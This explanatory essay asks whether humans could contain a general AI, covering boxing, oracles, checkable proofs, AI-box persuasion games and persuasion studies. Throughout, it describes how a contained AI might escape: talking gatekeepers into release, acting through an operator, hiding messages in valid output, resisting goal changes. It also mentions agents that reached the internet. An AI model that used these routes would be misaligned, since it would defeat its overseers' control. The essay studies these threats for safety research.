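# Could humans contain a general AI once it is built, and must safety measures come first?

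## What does it mean to contain an AI system, and what does the argument say?

AI containment, or boxing, means keeping an AI system from affecting the world except through channels that its operators choose and monitor. The aim is to study a system that nobody yet trusts before deciding whether to release it. Many writers on the risks of advanced AI have concluded that containment would fail against a capable enough system. They infer that whatever makes such a system safe must exist before the system does.

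A contained AI system might run on a computer in a locked room, with no cable or radio link to any network. Its only inputs are data that engineers load beforehand and questions that an operator types, and its only output is text on the operator's screen. A colleague reads a log of everything that passes in or out. The operator is a gatekeeper, a person who talks to a contained system and has the power to release it, here by plugging in a network cable. A system that may only answer questions is called an oracle. In practice, developers rely more on software than on physical isolation. They run a program in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that keeps it from reaching other systems, though the machine that hosts the sandbox may be online.

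Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) propose guidelines for writing container software that guards against information leaks, cyberattacks from inside, and social engineering, which means tricking or talking people into breaking their own rules. Bloom and Multicore, in *AI Boxing (Containment)*, reduce the problem to whether the keepers can stop the system from acting on the world and whether they can stop it from convincing them to let it out. Stronger technical barriers help with the first problem, but they don't stop an operator who has decided to connect the system to a network.

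The difficulty of containment also depends on how capable the system is. General intelligence here means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at about the level of a skilled human. Superintelligence means a system far better than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Measures that contain the first might not contain the second, and much of the dispute comes from writers having different kinds of system in mind.

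### Limiting a system and shaping its aims

Containment is one form of capability control, which means making a system safe by limiting what it can do. Alignment means making a system safe by giving it the aims its developers intend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made roughly this distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, calling the two approaches "capability control" and "motivation selection". *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) condenses Bostrom's list into eight methods, four of each kind.

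| Class | Method | What the developers do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability control | Boxing | Restrict the channels through which the system can affect the world | A computer with no network link, shielded against radio |
| Capability control | Incentives | Make cooperation pay better than defiance | Rewards that operators release one at a time and can destroy |
| Capability control | Stunting | Limit the system's hardware or its data | A slow processor with little memory |
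| Capability control | Tripwires | Test the system automatically and shut it down at signs of danger | A fake network port that triggers a shutdown |
| Alignment | Direct specification | Write down the rules or goals | Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics |
| Alignment | Domesticity | Give the system modest goals | An oracle that aims to answer accurately and change little else |
| Alignment | Indirect normativity | Give the system a procedure for working out what to value | "Do what we would have wished after long thought" |
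| Alignment | Augmentation | Start from a mind with acceptable motives and make it more capable | An enhanced emulation of a human brain |

Bostrom thought boxing was easy to do, suited to almost any design, compatible with most other methods, and unlikely to cause a disaster that would not have happened anyway. But he regarded capability control as a whole as temporary and auxiliary, and each of its methods has a weakness that recurs in the later debate. A system may doubt that its operators will deliver the promised rewards. A lightly stunted system may work out how to improve itself, while a heavily stunted one is ordinary software. A tripwire achieves nothing if impatient managers switch the system back on. According to the notes for *Superintelligence 13*, a session of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, the general problem is that boxing, stunting and tripwires stall a superintelligence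 without providing a way to use it safely at full capacity.

A developer can use both classes at once, and Bostrom recommended pairing a box with modest goals, so that the system could not escape and its goals would give it no reason to. How much the box adds depends on how well it holds a system whose alignment has failed. Suppose, for illustration, that alignment fails one time in ten. If the box holds nine out of ten misaligned systems, the overall chance of a misaligned system escaping is one in a hundred. If it holds only one in ten, the chance is nine in a hundred, only slightly lower than the one in ten without a box.

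### From Good's proviso to Bostrom's deadline

The argument usually starts from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reprints the passage, in which Good also called it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction.

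A Gizmodo article on the paper points out that people who quote the passage nearly always drop the proviso. They also tend to drop the paper's opening line, which says that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Together, these omissions obscure the fact that Good wanted the machine soon and expected the machine itself to provide the instructions for controlling it. His position is nearly the opposite of the view that safety must come first, which people often trace back to him.

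In *The coming technological singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. Vinge thought confinement was impractical in itself. He compared it to holding a person under house arrest with keepers who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with helpful advice that would incidentally set them free.

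Philosophers later treated the subject more carefully. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished internal constraints on a system's values and abilities from external constraints on its relations with people. The ideal external constraint would be a simulated world from which nothing leaks, but Chalmers judged this impossible, or at least pointless, because even observing such a world lets information out. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2012) took up this problem in *Leakproofing the singularity*, which defined a confinement problem for AI and proposed a protocol for more secure confinement. He claimed only that the protocol might delay the harm while people enjoyed some of the benefits. According to Alfonseca and colleagues, he also held that nobody should let an AI out of the box under any circumstances.

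Bostrom added that both classes of control method would have to be in place before a system reached superintelligence, as John Danaher explains in an essay on Bostrom's book for the IEET, a think tank concerned with emerging technology. After that, the system might hold a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to take over from humanity if it tried, and people might no longer be able to constrain it.

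### The argument in six steps

Put together from these writers, the argument runs as follows.

1. Developers build an AI system at or above human level.
2. To be useful, the system needs some channel to the world.
3. A sufficiently capable system can exploit any such channel.
4. Some systems of that kind would have reason to do so.
5. Once such a system is out, people could not bring it back.

So developers cannot rely on containment.

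6. Safety measures that do not rely on containment take time to develop, and developers cannot add them afterwards.

So those measures must be ready before the system is.

Step 1 is a supposition, and the argument does not depend on when it comes true. Step 2 reflects a trade-off that nearly everyone accepts, since a perfectly sealed machine would be useless to its owners. People in the debate disagree about how narrow a channel can be and still be useful.

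The word "sufficiently" in step 3 creates a difficulty. Step 1 covers systems at or above human level, and a system at the bottom of that range may fall well short of what step 3 requires. Chalmers distinguishes three levels: AI at or above the level of an average human, "AI+" above the most intelligent human, and "AI++" at least as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. He thought that AI++ would almost certainly escape a virtual world if it wanted to. He thought the prospects for containment were better in the early stages of AI and AI+, and expected at least an initial period in which people could observe such systems without giving them control. The argument is therefore strongest for superintelligence. To apply it to a human-level general AI, a defender has to show either that human-level ability is enough, or that a human-level system would soon become, or design, something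 much more capable. The transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence is called takeoff, which is fast if it takes days or weeks and slow if it takes years.

Step 4 is a weaker claim than critics sometimes suppose. It does not assume that machines would resent captivity, or that every system would try to leave. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), an earlier paper by the three researchers who wrote the container guidelines, argues that some goals would give a system reason to tamper with its tests or copy itself elsewhere. It also notes that careful developers will want to test a new system before using it, but that testing a system of human-level intelligence or above may itself be unsafe. The container therefore has to work during the tests meant to establish whether it is needed.

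Step 5 concerns loss of control, a state in which people can no longer reliably steer, correct or stop an AI system. This could happen through a single system's bid for power. Joe Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* describes a messier version, in which many systems with different motives go rogue separately and keep competing with one another and with humans, but still end up with all the power. Either version would satisfy step 5, as would any other failure too severe to recover from. Writers on AI risk call the first occasion when such a failure could happen the "first critical try".

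### Three ways to mean "it cannot be contained"

People who say that nobody could contain an advanced AI may mean any of three things, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

The boldest claim is that containment is impossible in principle, however good the engineering. Alfonseca and colleagues defend a version of this claim, about what they call total containment, by proving that whether a given program will harm people is undecidable. A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no single program can answer it correctly for every input. Supporting such a claim requires a mathematical proof and an argument that the proof applies to real machines, because no number of escapes could show that containment is impossible in principle.

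A more modest claim is that containment would fail in practice. Perfect boxes may be possible, but the ones people build will have flaws, and tired or gullible people will run them. Vinge's house-arrest analogy and Chalmers's "almost certainly" are versions of this claim. Experiments and incidents provide direct evidence about it. In the break-outs of 2026, for example, several of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) gained access to the internet. But such evidence comes from particular boxes and systems, and applying it to better boxes or cleverer systems requires a further argument.

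Developers also might not seriously attempt containment, however clever the system is and even if a perfect box were available. Chalmers remarked that safety constraints may slow development or weaken its results, and that financial, intellectual or military competition would then push developers towards ignoring them. The reading group's notes in *Superintelligence 13* add that one developer's caution does not bind the others, so an unconstrained system built elsewhere could overtake a contained one. On this version of the argument, steps 2 and 3 hardly matter, because the system has no need to exploit a narrow channel if its owners have already given it a wide one for commercial reasons. The relevant evidence is how companies and governments behave.

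The practical claim is enough to support the interim conclusion that developers cannot rely on containment, since repeated failures would justify distrust even without a proof that containment is impossible. The in-principle claim would matter mainly to someone who hoped to rely permanently on containment alone and needed to know whether that hope was coherent.

### Why the deadline needs steps 5 and 6

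Steps 1 to 4 do not by themselves show that safety measures must come first. Suppose they are all true, so that somebody builds a capable system and gives it a channel, and it escapes because it has reason to. If people could then find the system, shut it down, repair the flaw and try again, the escape would be a damaging setback that they could learn from. They could make the technology safe by trial and error as it developed, as happened with many earlier machines. Software security has largely worked this way, with attackers finding holes, defenders patching them, and each new version becoming a little harder to break. Only step 5 rules out this kind of recovery, and it does not follow from the first four steps, because a system able to escape a sandbox may still be unable to survive a determined effort to switch it off.

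This is also where well-informed people disagree. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used a group of language models to extract the premises behind opinions voiced on the Lex Fridman interview podcast. One of their comparisons is between Yampolskiy and the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about what current technology can do. LeCun expects countermeasures to follow each breakthrough, and new techniques to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy thinks that permanent control would require software to stay free of bugs for a century or more, and that existential risks, unlike cybersecurity failures, allow no second chance. The analysis traces their disagreement to how fast capability will arrive and whether failures are recoverable, questions that fall largely under step 5. It covers what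 the two men said in interviews and does not judge who is right.

Now suppose that step 5 is also true but step 6 is false. An escape would be final, yet developers have a reliable alignment method that they can apply in an afternoon. They would still have to apply it before the system became dangerous, but nobody would need to spend years preparing. Step 6 therefore makes two separate claims, and a critic could accept either one and reject the other. The first is that safety measures cannot be added afterwards, so they must be in place before the system becomes dangerous. The second is that the measures take time, so work on them must start well before then.

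"Afterwards" is ambiguous too. If it means after the system has escaped, the claim mostly follows from step 5, since people can hardly correct a system they cannot recapture. Bostrom meant an earlier point, when the system becomes capable. A capable system with settled goals would have reason to resist changes to them, because the changes would make it less likely to achieve its existing goals. Alignment might therefore be hard to add even while the system was still in its box. But if a contained machine met Good's proviso and was docile enough to explain how to control it, part of the safety work could wait for the machine's help, and the box would only have to hold until people got that help.

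Steps 5 and 6 can also hold without the claim that boxes fail. Bostrom's deadline applies to capability control as much as to alignment, because somebody who trusted boxes completely would still have to build one before switching on the machine. The failure of containment changes which measures have to meet the deadline. Engineers know how to start building a box, but finding a dependable way to give a machine the right aims may take research whose length nobody can estimate.

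Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, describe a current school of thought that rests on these two steps. Its members hold that people could not regain control of a superintelligence pursuing goals incompatible with human interests, and that techniques for keeping control are not on course to be ready in time. A rival school also expects very rapid progress and a decisive strategic advantage, but believes that the system's operators will keep control of it and gain that advantage. Its members could fully accept step 6 without alarm, because they expect the necessary techniques to be ready in time.

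## Can a system be isolated and still be useful?

Step 2 of the argument holds that a useful system needs some channel to the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this point in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book against building superintelligence. Burying a computer under a dozen metres of concrete and never going near it would stop it from affecting the world, but its owners would get nothing for their money. Any channel they open to benefit from the system also gives it a way to act on the world.

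Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a system that may talk to only one person, Alice, whose employers hope to get new technology through her. People could not have invented this technology unaided, so Alice has to carry out steps that she doesn't fully understand. The system can therefore act in the world through her while she is just doing her job. This danger is separate from the risk that it persuades her to break a rule.

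The example depends on Alice's ignorance. If she could check each result independently, she would be more like the system's customer than someone acting on its behalf. So the dilemma depends on how little output a system can produce and still be worth running, and on how much of that output people can check.

### Sealing a simulated world

Chalmers's simulated world poses the same dilemma, because it leaks as soon as anybody observes it. He also argues for restricting the information that goes in, since a superintelligence that had read human texts could model its observers' psychology and behave in whatever way would get it released. Its keepers would therefore have to avoid talking to it, withhold all information about people, and remove any quirks suggesting that its world had a designer. *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation* (Wood, 2009), a report on the talk where Chalmers presented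 the idea, quotes him as calling this restriction on incoming information the key to control. In a later reply to critics, Chalmers added that the greatest danger of leakage comes from simulations that somebody observes, and that those run unobserved, with only statistics collected at the end, should be much safer.

Keeping information about the world from a system makes it much less useful. It can't design drugs without any information about human bodies, or advise governments without any information about them.

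Chalmers, who had more hope of containing early systems, suggested giving their simulated world simple physics and running their minds outside it, to make it harder for them to reach and improve their own workings. If the people running the simulation disliked what they saw, they could slow it down rather than delete the systems, since deleting conscious systems might be a form of genocide. If they liked what they saw, they could remove the barriers in stages, starting with limited communication. Later writers sometimes leave out Chalmers's hope of containing early systems. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), by Yampolskiy, quotes an earlier statement that researchers generally think confinement is impossible to maintain. That statement cites Chalmers's remark about leakproof worlds as an example, although the remark concerns only a perfect seal.

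### How much an answer lets out

Other proposals limit what the system can output. The narrowest useful channel carries a single yes or no. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), a review of the debate, called this a promising strategy, and Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, worked out what it would require. They assume an oracle of unlimited intelligence whose overriding goal is to escape, and at least one possible message that would let it do so. Its operators therefore write a list of permitted answers that excludes any such message. A list containing only "yes" and "no" is very likely to be safe.

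Longer lists of yes-or-no answers are more useful but harder to vet. An oracle that gives twenty such answers is choosing one of 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible messages. That is enough to pick out the best candidate from a library of a million chemical compounds. But someone who spent one minute considering each possible message, eight hours a day, would need about six years to consider them all. Each further question doubles the number of possible messages.

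This number limits how precisely the oracle can steer its keepers, but it doesn't measure harm. If the keepers wrote the questions, every message is a string of answers to them, and most of those strings may be harmless. But a single bit can do great damage if people rely on it for a serious enough decision, for instance when they ask whether the system is safe to release.

Rationing can also fail when people combine answers. Suppose the keepers trust messages of up to five bits, which allow 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and needs ten bits. They could ask two oracles for five bits each, but the combined answer might be dangerous even if each half is harmless. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this safe only if the keepers can judge the first oracle's answer, reward it and shut it down before consulting the second. Each oracle must also pursue only the reward for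 its next answer, or it could spread a plan over many answers. Since this is a requirement on the system's aims, even containment this strict depends on a little alignment.

Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, allows longer answers and tries to remove the motive for manipulation:

1. The keepers ask about something measurable, such as a company's profit next year.
2. The oracle answers, and a random draw decides whether anybody will read the answer.
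3. Usually people will read it. The oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before they do.
4. Occasionally the draw hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The reward is I × S(F, o), where o is the oracle's answer, F is the true value, and I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise. The score S could be −(F − o)², which is highest on average when o equals the expected value of F. The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating the reader. Its best policy is to forecast what would happen if nobody saw the forecast.

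Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. They made published forecasts partly self-fulfilling, so that a company due to earn 6 would earn 7.8 if the network publicly forecast 6. During training, the network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones. The scoring rule worked as intended, but its drawback is that people receive forecasts of what would happen if no forecast were published. The experiment provides little evidence about whether developers could give a superintelligence exactly this goal, or keep it from interfering with the automatic scorer.

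Neither restriction applies to an ordinary oracle, which answers freely in words. *Thinking inside the box*, by Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, reports considerable difficulties even with this narrow kind of AI. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposes studying these difficulties through a game in which a player receives advice from an oracle that may secretly want the player to lose. The odds are set so that always ignoring the advice works better than always following it, and the question is whether a careful player can do better than both strategies. The paper describes oracles as only moderately promising and likely to work for a short time at best.

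*The AGI Containment Problem* sorts containment measures by the burden they place on developers. A light measure, such as an off switch within reach, takes about as much effort as adopting a new software library. A medium one noticeably hurts performance or slows development. A heavy one severely reduces the system's usefulness, and the paper puts multiple-choice answers in this class despite describing them as effective. It recommends restricting communication more as systems improve. Past some level of intelligence, nobody should hold two-way conversations with an untrusted system, and past a higher level, even its log files need careful handling. According to the paper, systems in 2016 needed no more than light measures, and developers would probably not adopt even those. It also argues that light measures would probably not be enough for a system that could improve itself.

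### Answers that nobody has to trust

People can safely accept some answers from an untrusted source because they can check them. The AI researcher Paul Christiano explored this possibility in 2010 in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* One of his examples was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. An isolated, hostile AI could supply the proof, and a filter could pass it on only if it was valid. Christiano worried that a valid proof might still contain a hidden message, because a theorem has many proofs and the AI can choose which one to give. He wrote in the companion essay, *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, that a checked answer is safest when only one correct answer exists.

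Christiano suggested removing the author's choice by recovering the shortest proof one bit at a time, using a fresh copy of the system for each question and destroying any copy that failed to deliver. Readers objected that the copies might cooperate, or that the threat of destruction might not constrain them, and Christiano added a note saying the scheme did not work at all.

The example became real in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the rules of logic and the foundations of mathematics. *A claimed proof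 of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several proof checkers accepted every step. Two of those checkers have themselves been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. These checks did not require anyone to trust Claude or even understand the argument.

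So the dilemma has at least one exception. An AI system produced a proof of great value, and people established that it was sound without relying on the system. At forty characters a line, the proof's 17 million lines come to more than five billion bits before compression, far more than a twenty-bit answer.

The check settled whether the theorem was true, but someone containing a hostile system would need to know more than that. Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that five days after the announcement, a group at Anthropic posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. The original was more than 200 times longer, which gives some idea of how much freedom an author has in writing a valid proof. Nobody has reported a hidden message in the original, but the checkers were not looking for one. They worked on an inert export, so malicious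 code in the source files could not affect the check. But people first had to compile those files on their own machines to produce the export.

People also wanted to understand the proof, and they used channels with much weaker checks to do so. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with help from Claude and two other AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims without proving any of them outright. Before the release, Alpöge worked with Claude for months in the kind of two-way conversation that a strict keeper would forbid. The final check guarded against an error in the result, but it could not have protected Alpöge from manipulation during those months.

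Checkers can have bugs too. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs during 2026, which prompted him to work on a checker with a proof of its own correctness. He has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

People can also misread what a check covers. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers written by AI, and Xena's post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% came with Lean code. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quotes the same post as saying that for about 38 of 290 results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that Lean code was attached could easily have assumed so.

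### Work that people can only partly check

The Riemann proof was easy to verify because people had agreed beforehand on exactly what they wanted and had a procedure for checking, with little effort, whether they had got it. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) treats mathematical software as a limited kind of oracle for similar reasons. Most of what people hope to get from advanced AI only partly meets these conditions.

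Large software comes closest. Amazon's cloud business uses Lean to check Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. According to the Lean project's website, engineers prove security properties of a simplified model of Cedar and then test whether the production code behaves like the model, so the proof does not cover the code that customers run. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes building a complete web application in Lean and concludes that developers can make such a program correct by construction only "partly". Even a full proof would cover only the properties that someone thought to specify, and nobody knows how to specify "does nothing harmful" in general.

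Checking a drug means testing it on people. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that their counterfactual oracle gives useful answers about a treatment only if someone runs the trial whenever the oracle's answer stays hidden. Trials are slow and expensive, and they measure only the effects their designers chose, over the period they could afford. A trial could show that a compound shrinks tumours without revealing a harm that appears ten years later. It also tests only the finished drug, not everything Alice did to make it.

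Policy advice is even harder to check, because following it changes the outcome. A forecast that a bank will fail can cause the failure and so look accurate, and nobody can rerun a decade to see how a country would have done under the policy it rejected. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest using comparisons for such questions. To judge an oracle's choice of research project, for example, a funder could also pay for a project picked at random and see which turned out better. That gives some evidence of how good the advice was, but little about whether it also served some other purpose.

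Yudkowsky and Soares stress that last gap. They compare checking that a superintelligence's invention does what its label says and nothing else to checking a machine built by aliens with a motive to deceive. Tests can often show whether the machine does what its owners asked for, but it is much harder to show that it does nothing else. The dilemma is therefore weak for mathematics but strong for medicine and government, where much of the promised benefit lies. A keeper who accepted only fully checkable answers would still have a valuable machine, though not the kind most developers say they are building.

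### Whether developers would try

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers want to confine an AI to a narrow channel, as the discussion so far has assumed. They say companies now make every effort to connect their models to the internet, though sceptics used to say nobody would be foolish enough to give a powerful AI much freedom. The models have no internet access during training, but the computers that train them usually do. Developers let models run code, and the restrictions on that code regularly fail. Microsoft and Apple have promoted assistants that can see a user's email, photos and calendar. Assistants earn more if they can read email and use the web.

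These examples show where ordinary commercial products are heading, and they fit the prediction in *The AGI Containment Problem* that competitive projects would find heavy measures too burdensome. But they don't show that developers treat every model this way. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the October papers came from a model that OpenAI had not released. The public received the model's mathematics without access to the model, which resembles what defenders of oracles recommend.

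Containment limits what a model can reach, so a company that only withholds a model from its customers has not contained it. The company can still give the model tools, private data and a network connection inside its own offices, where a capable system may be most valuable. One developer's caution also does not bind the others. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* points out that even a foolproof method of control would need worldwide enforcement against both commercial and military incentives.

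People can give up isolation even when nobody stands to profit. Rubinstein checked the original Riemann proof with Claude Code, an AI agent, on the University of Waterloo's servers. One of the tools for checking the shorter proof normally runs inside a sandbox, but the university's computing cluster did not allow sandboxes, so Rubinstein ran it without one. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran the same tool with the sandbox on and got the same result.

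## Could a contained system persuade people to release it?

No AI system asked Rubinstein to run the proof checker without its sandbox, but a contained system might get out by asking its gatekeeper to release it. Containment would then last only as long as the gatekeeper kept refusing.

Many people aren't worried that a contained system could persuade someone to release it. They argue that it can only produce text, and that a person who has resolved to refuse can keep refusing whatever they read. Yudkowsky heard this argument so often that he bet money against it in a series of games he called AI-box experiments.

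### The games of 2002

Yudkowsky's own page on the games records two in which he played the AI. Nathan Russell was the gatekeeper in March 2002, and David McFadzean was the gatekeeper in July. The players typed in a private chat channel, and the gatekeeper had to keep talking for at least two hours. Yudkowsky would pay Russell $10, or McFadzean $20, for keeping him in the box. Both men let him out. Yudkowsky (2002) says in the email *Re: AI-Box Experiments* that the second game overran to about four hours.

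At the time, the players had agreed only on secrecy and the minimum length. Yudkowsky wrote the fuller rules afterwards, though he states that he had followed the AI player's rules in both games. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats. Only a deliberate, voluntary release counts, so the AI player can't win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words. The gatekeeper can resist by any means, including bad logic and stepping out of character, but must keep talking.

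Other rules help the AI player. One gatekeeper decides alone whether to release the AI and may not consult friends. If the gatekeeper asks to test a cancer cure or inspect the AI's code, the AI player makes up the result. A real gatekeeper could run some of those tests independently.

The players may reveal only the game's outcome unless both consent to reveal more. In a second email, Yudkowsky explained that people who read a transcript would decide that it wouldn't have convinced them, and would go on believing they were safe. Hal Finney, a member of the same mailing list, wondered how committed the gatekeepers had been, and suggested that other people question them in public before the next game.

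### Later games

Yudkowsky described three more games in his essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* People had begun offering him stakes in the thousands of dollars, and he suspected that they were curious rather than convinced that no AI could persuade them. He won the first of these games, lost the next two and then stopped playing. He denies bribing anyone or having a special trick.

Other people have also played the game. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports winning once in each role, holding out as gatekeeper against Fjoelsvider and, as the AI, persuading SoundLogic to open the box. Tuxedage also reported three losses in 2013. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes how Datawitch, who had been certain of winning, gave in to a housemate called Ra after about four hours. Two readers replied that they had played gatekeeper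 and won.

| Who played the AI | Gatekeeper opened the box | Gatekeeper held out |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2002 | 2 | 0 |
| Yudkowsky, later games for higher stakes | 1 | 2 |
| Tuxedage, 2013 | 1 | 3 |
| Fjoelsvider, 2013 | 0 | 1 |
| Ra | 1 | 0 |
| Opponents of two readers who replied to Datawitch | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 8 |

The count is certainly incomplete. One of Tuxedage's readers, who admitted their memory was poor, recalled a blogger's series in which every gatekeeper but one opened the box. However, a winning gatekeeper suspected that people who win as expected seldom write about it.

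These games do refute the claim that nobody could be persuaded, since a single honest release would be enough to refute it. They also undermine the usual reason for believing it. Both gatekeepers of 2002 had said they couldn't imagine any words that would change their minds, and Datawitch couldn't imagine losing to an ordinary human. All three were persuaded by people who had only a few hours to do it. Someone's failure to imagine a persuasive argument is therefore poor evidence that a superintelligence could not find one.

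Because of the secrecy, outsiders mostly have to take the players' word for what happened. One of Datawitch's readers pointed out that a gatekeeper might have been persuaded only to say they had released the AI, perhaps to make people take AI risk more seriously. The best outside check is from a commenter who read the log of Tuxedage's game with SoundLogic and confirmed that the game followed the rules.

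Five releases in thirteen games do not establish a success rate. The players volunteered, and Yudkowsky at first accepted only people who recommended boxing and said they could not imagine being persuaded. Ra and Datawitch live together and played for no money. Tuxedage changed the rules to stop gatekeepers from ignoring what the AI player wrote. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

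The gatekeepers also knew that no dangerous machine would get loose if they gave in. Commenters in *AI box role plays* disagree about which way this biases the result. One thinks a real gatekeeper would be harder to persuade, since the world might depend on the decision. Another replies that a player who wants to win can ignore every consequence in the story, whereas a real gatekeeper might decide that opening the box would do more good than harm. Both effects are plausible, and the games don't show which is larger.

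### Why prisoners rarely talk their way out

Prisoners have strong reasons to argue for their release and years to do it, yet very few get out by persuading a guard. The contributor Arenamontanus raised this objection in Byzantine Laser's thread *The AI Box Experiment*, on a role-playing game's forum, and credited it to a colleague. Arenamontanus suggested that a prison relies on a system rather than on one person, as the AI box experiment does. Other people check a guard's decisions, and the prison can punish a disloyal guard. Byzantine Laser added that a prisoner who wins over the guard on the cell block still has to get past another at the front door, who has much less interest in helping. A third contributor observed that psychologists regularly talk to prisoners without carrying keys.

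An AI developer could copy these arrangements. One team would talk to the system, a second team that never saw its messages would control the network links, and both would have to approve a release. The rules of the AI-box game exclude all of this. Yudkowsky listed committees of gatekeepers among the variants others might try, but said he did not have time to run them himself.

However, the people who make an institution's decisions need evidence. A parole board may hear from the prisoner and read reports by staff who know the prisoner well. Keeping the keys from the psychologist does little good if the board trusts a report that the prisoner has influenced. The developer's second team would have the same problem, because it would have to judge the system's safety largely from the system's answers and its behaviour under test, or from the first team's opinion. One of Datawitch's readers thought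 this already applied to leading developers, whose staff read a model's output as part of deciding whether to approve it for contact with the world.

A court can also sentence someone to life without parole, so that the prisoner has no parole board to persuade. A developer who ruled out release in this way would give up the main purpose of the box, which is to find out whether the system can safely leave it. Any institution willing to release a safe system has to accept some evidence of safety, and a deceptive system could try to produce that evidence. As Arenamontanus noted, the system may not even need formal release if people act on its advice, which was the problem with Alice.

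The record from prisons is still good evidence that an institution is much harder to persuade than one person in a chat channel. It is less clear how far this evidence applies to superintelligence, because prisoners are no cleverer on average than the people who judge them.

### Measured persuasion

There is much better data on how far AI can move opinions and raise donations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was human or AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

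The 56 human persuaders were debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them.

| Human persuaders | Average movement they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
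|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. They increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

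The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' pace, roughly 50 words every minute and a half, it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of factual claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to 12. This suggests that a gatekeeper could easily reduce the risk by having the system's messages shortened and delayed. But the system would still be as persuasive as a champion debater, and a more capable one might make better use of each word.

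Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in ordinary use by assigning 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21 points.

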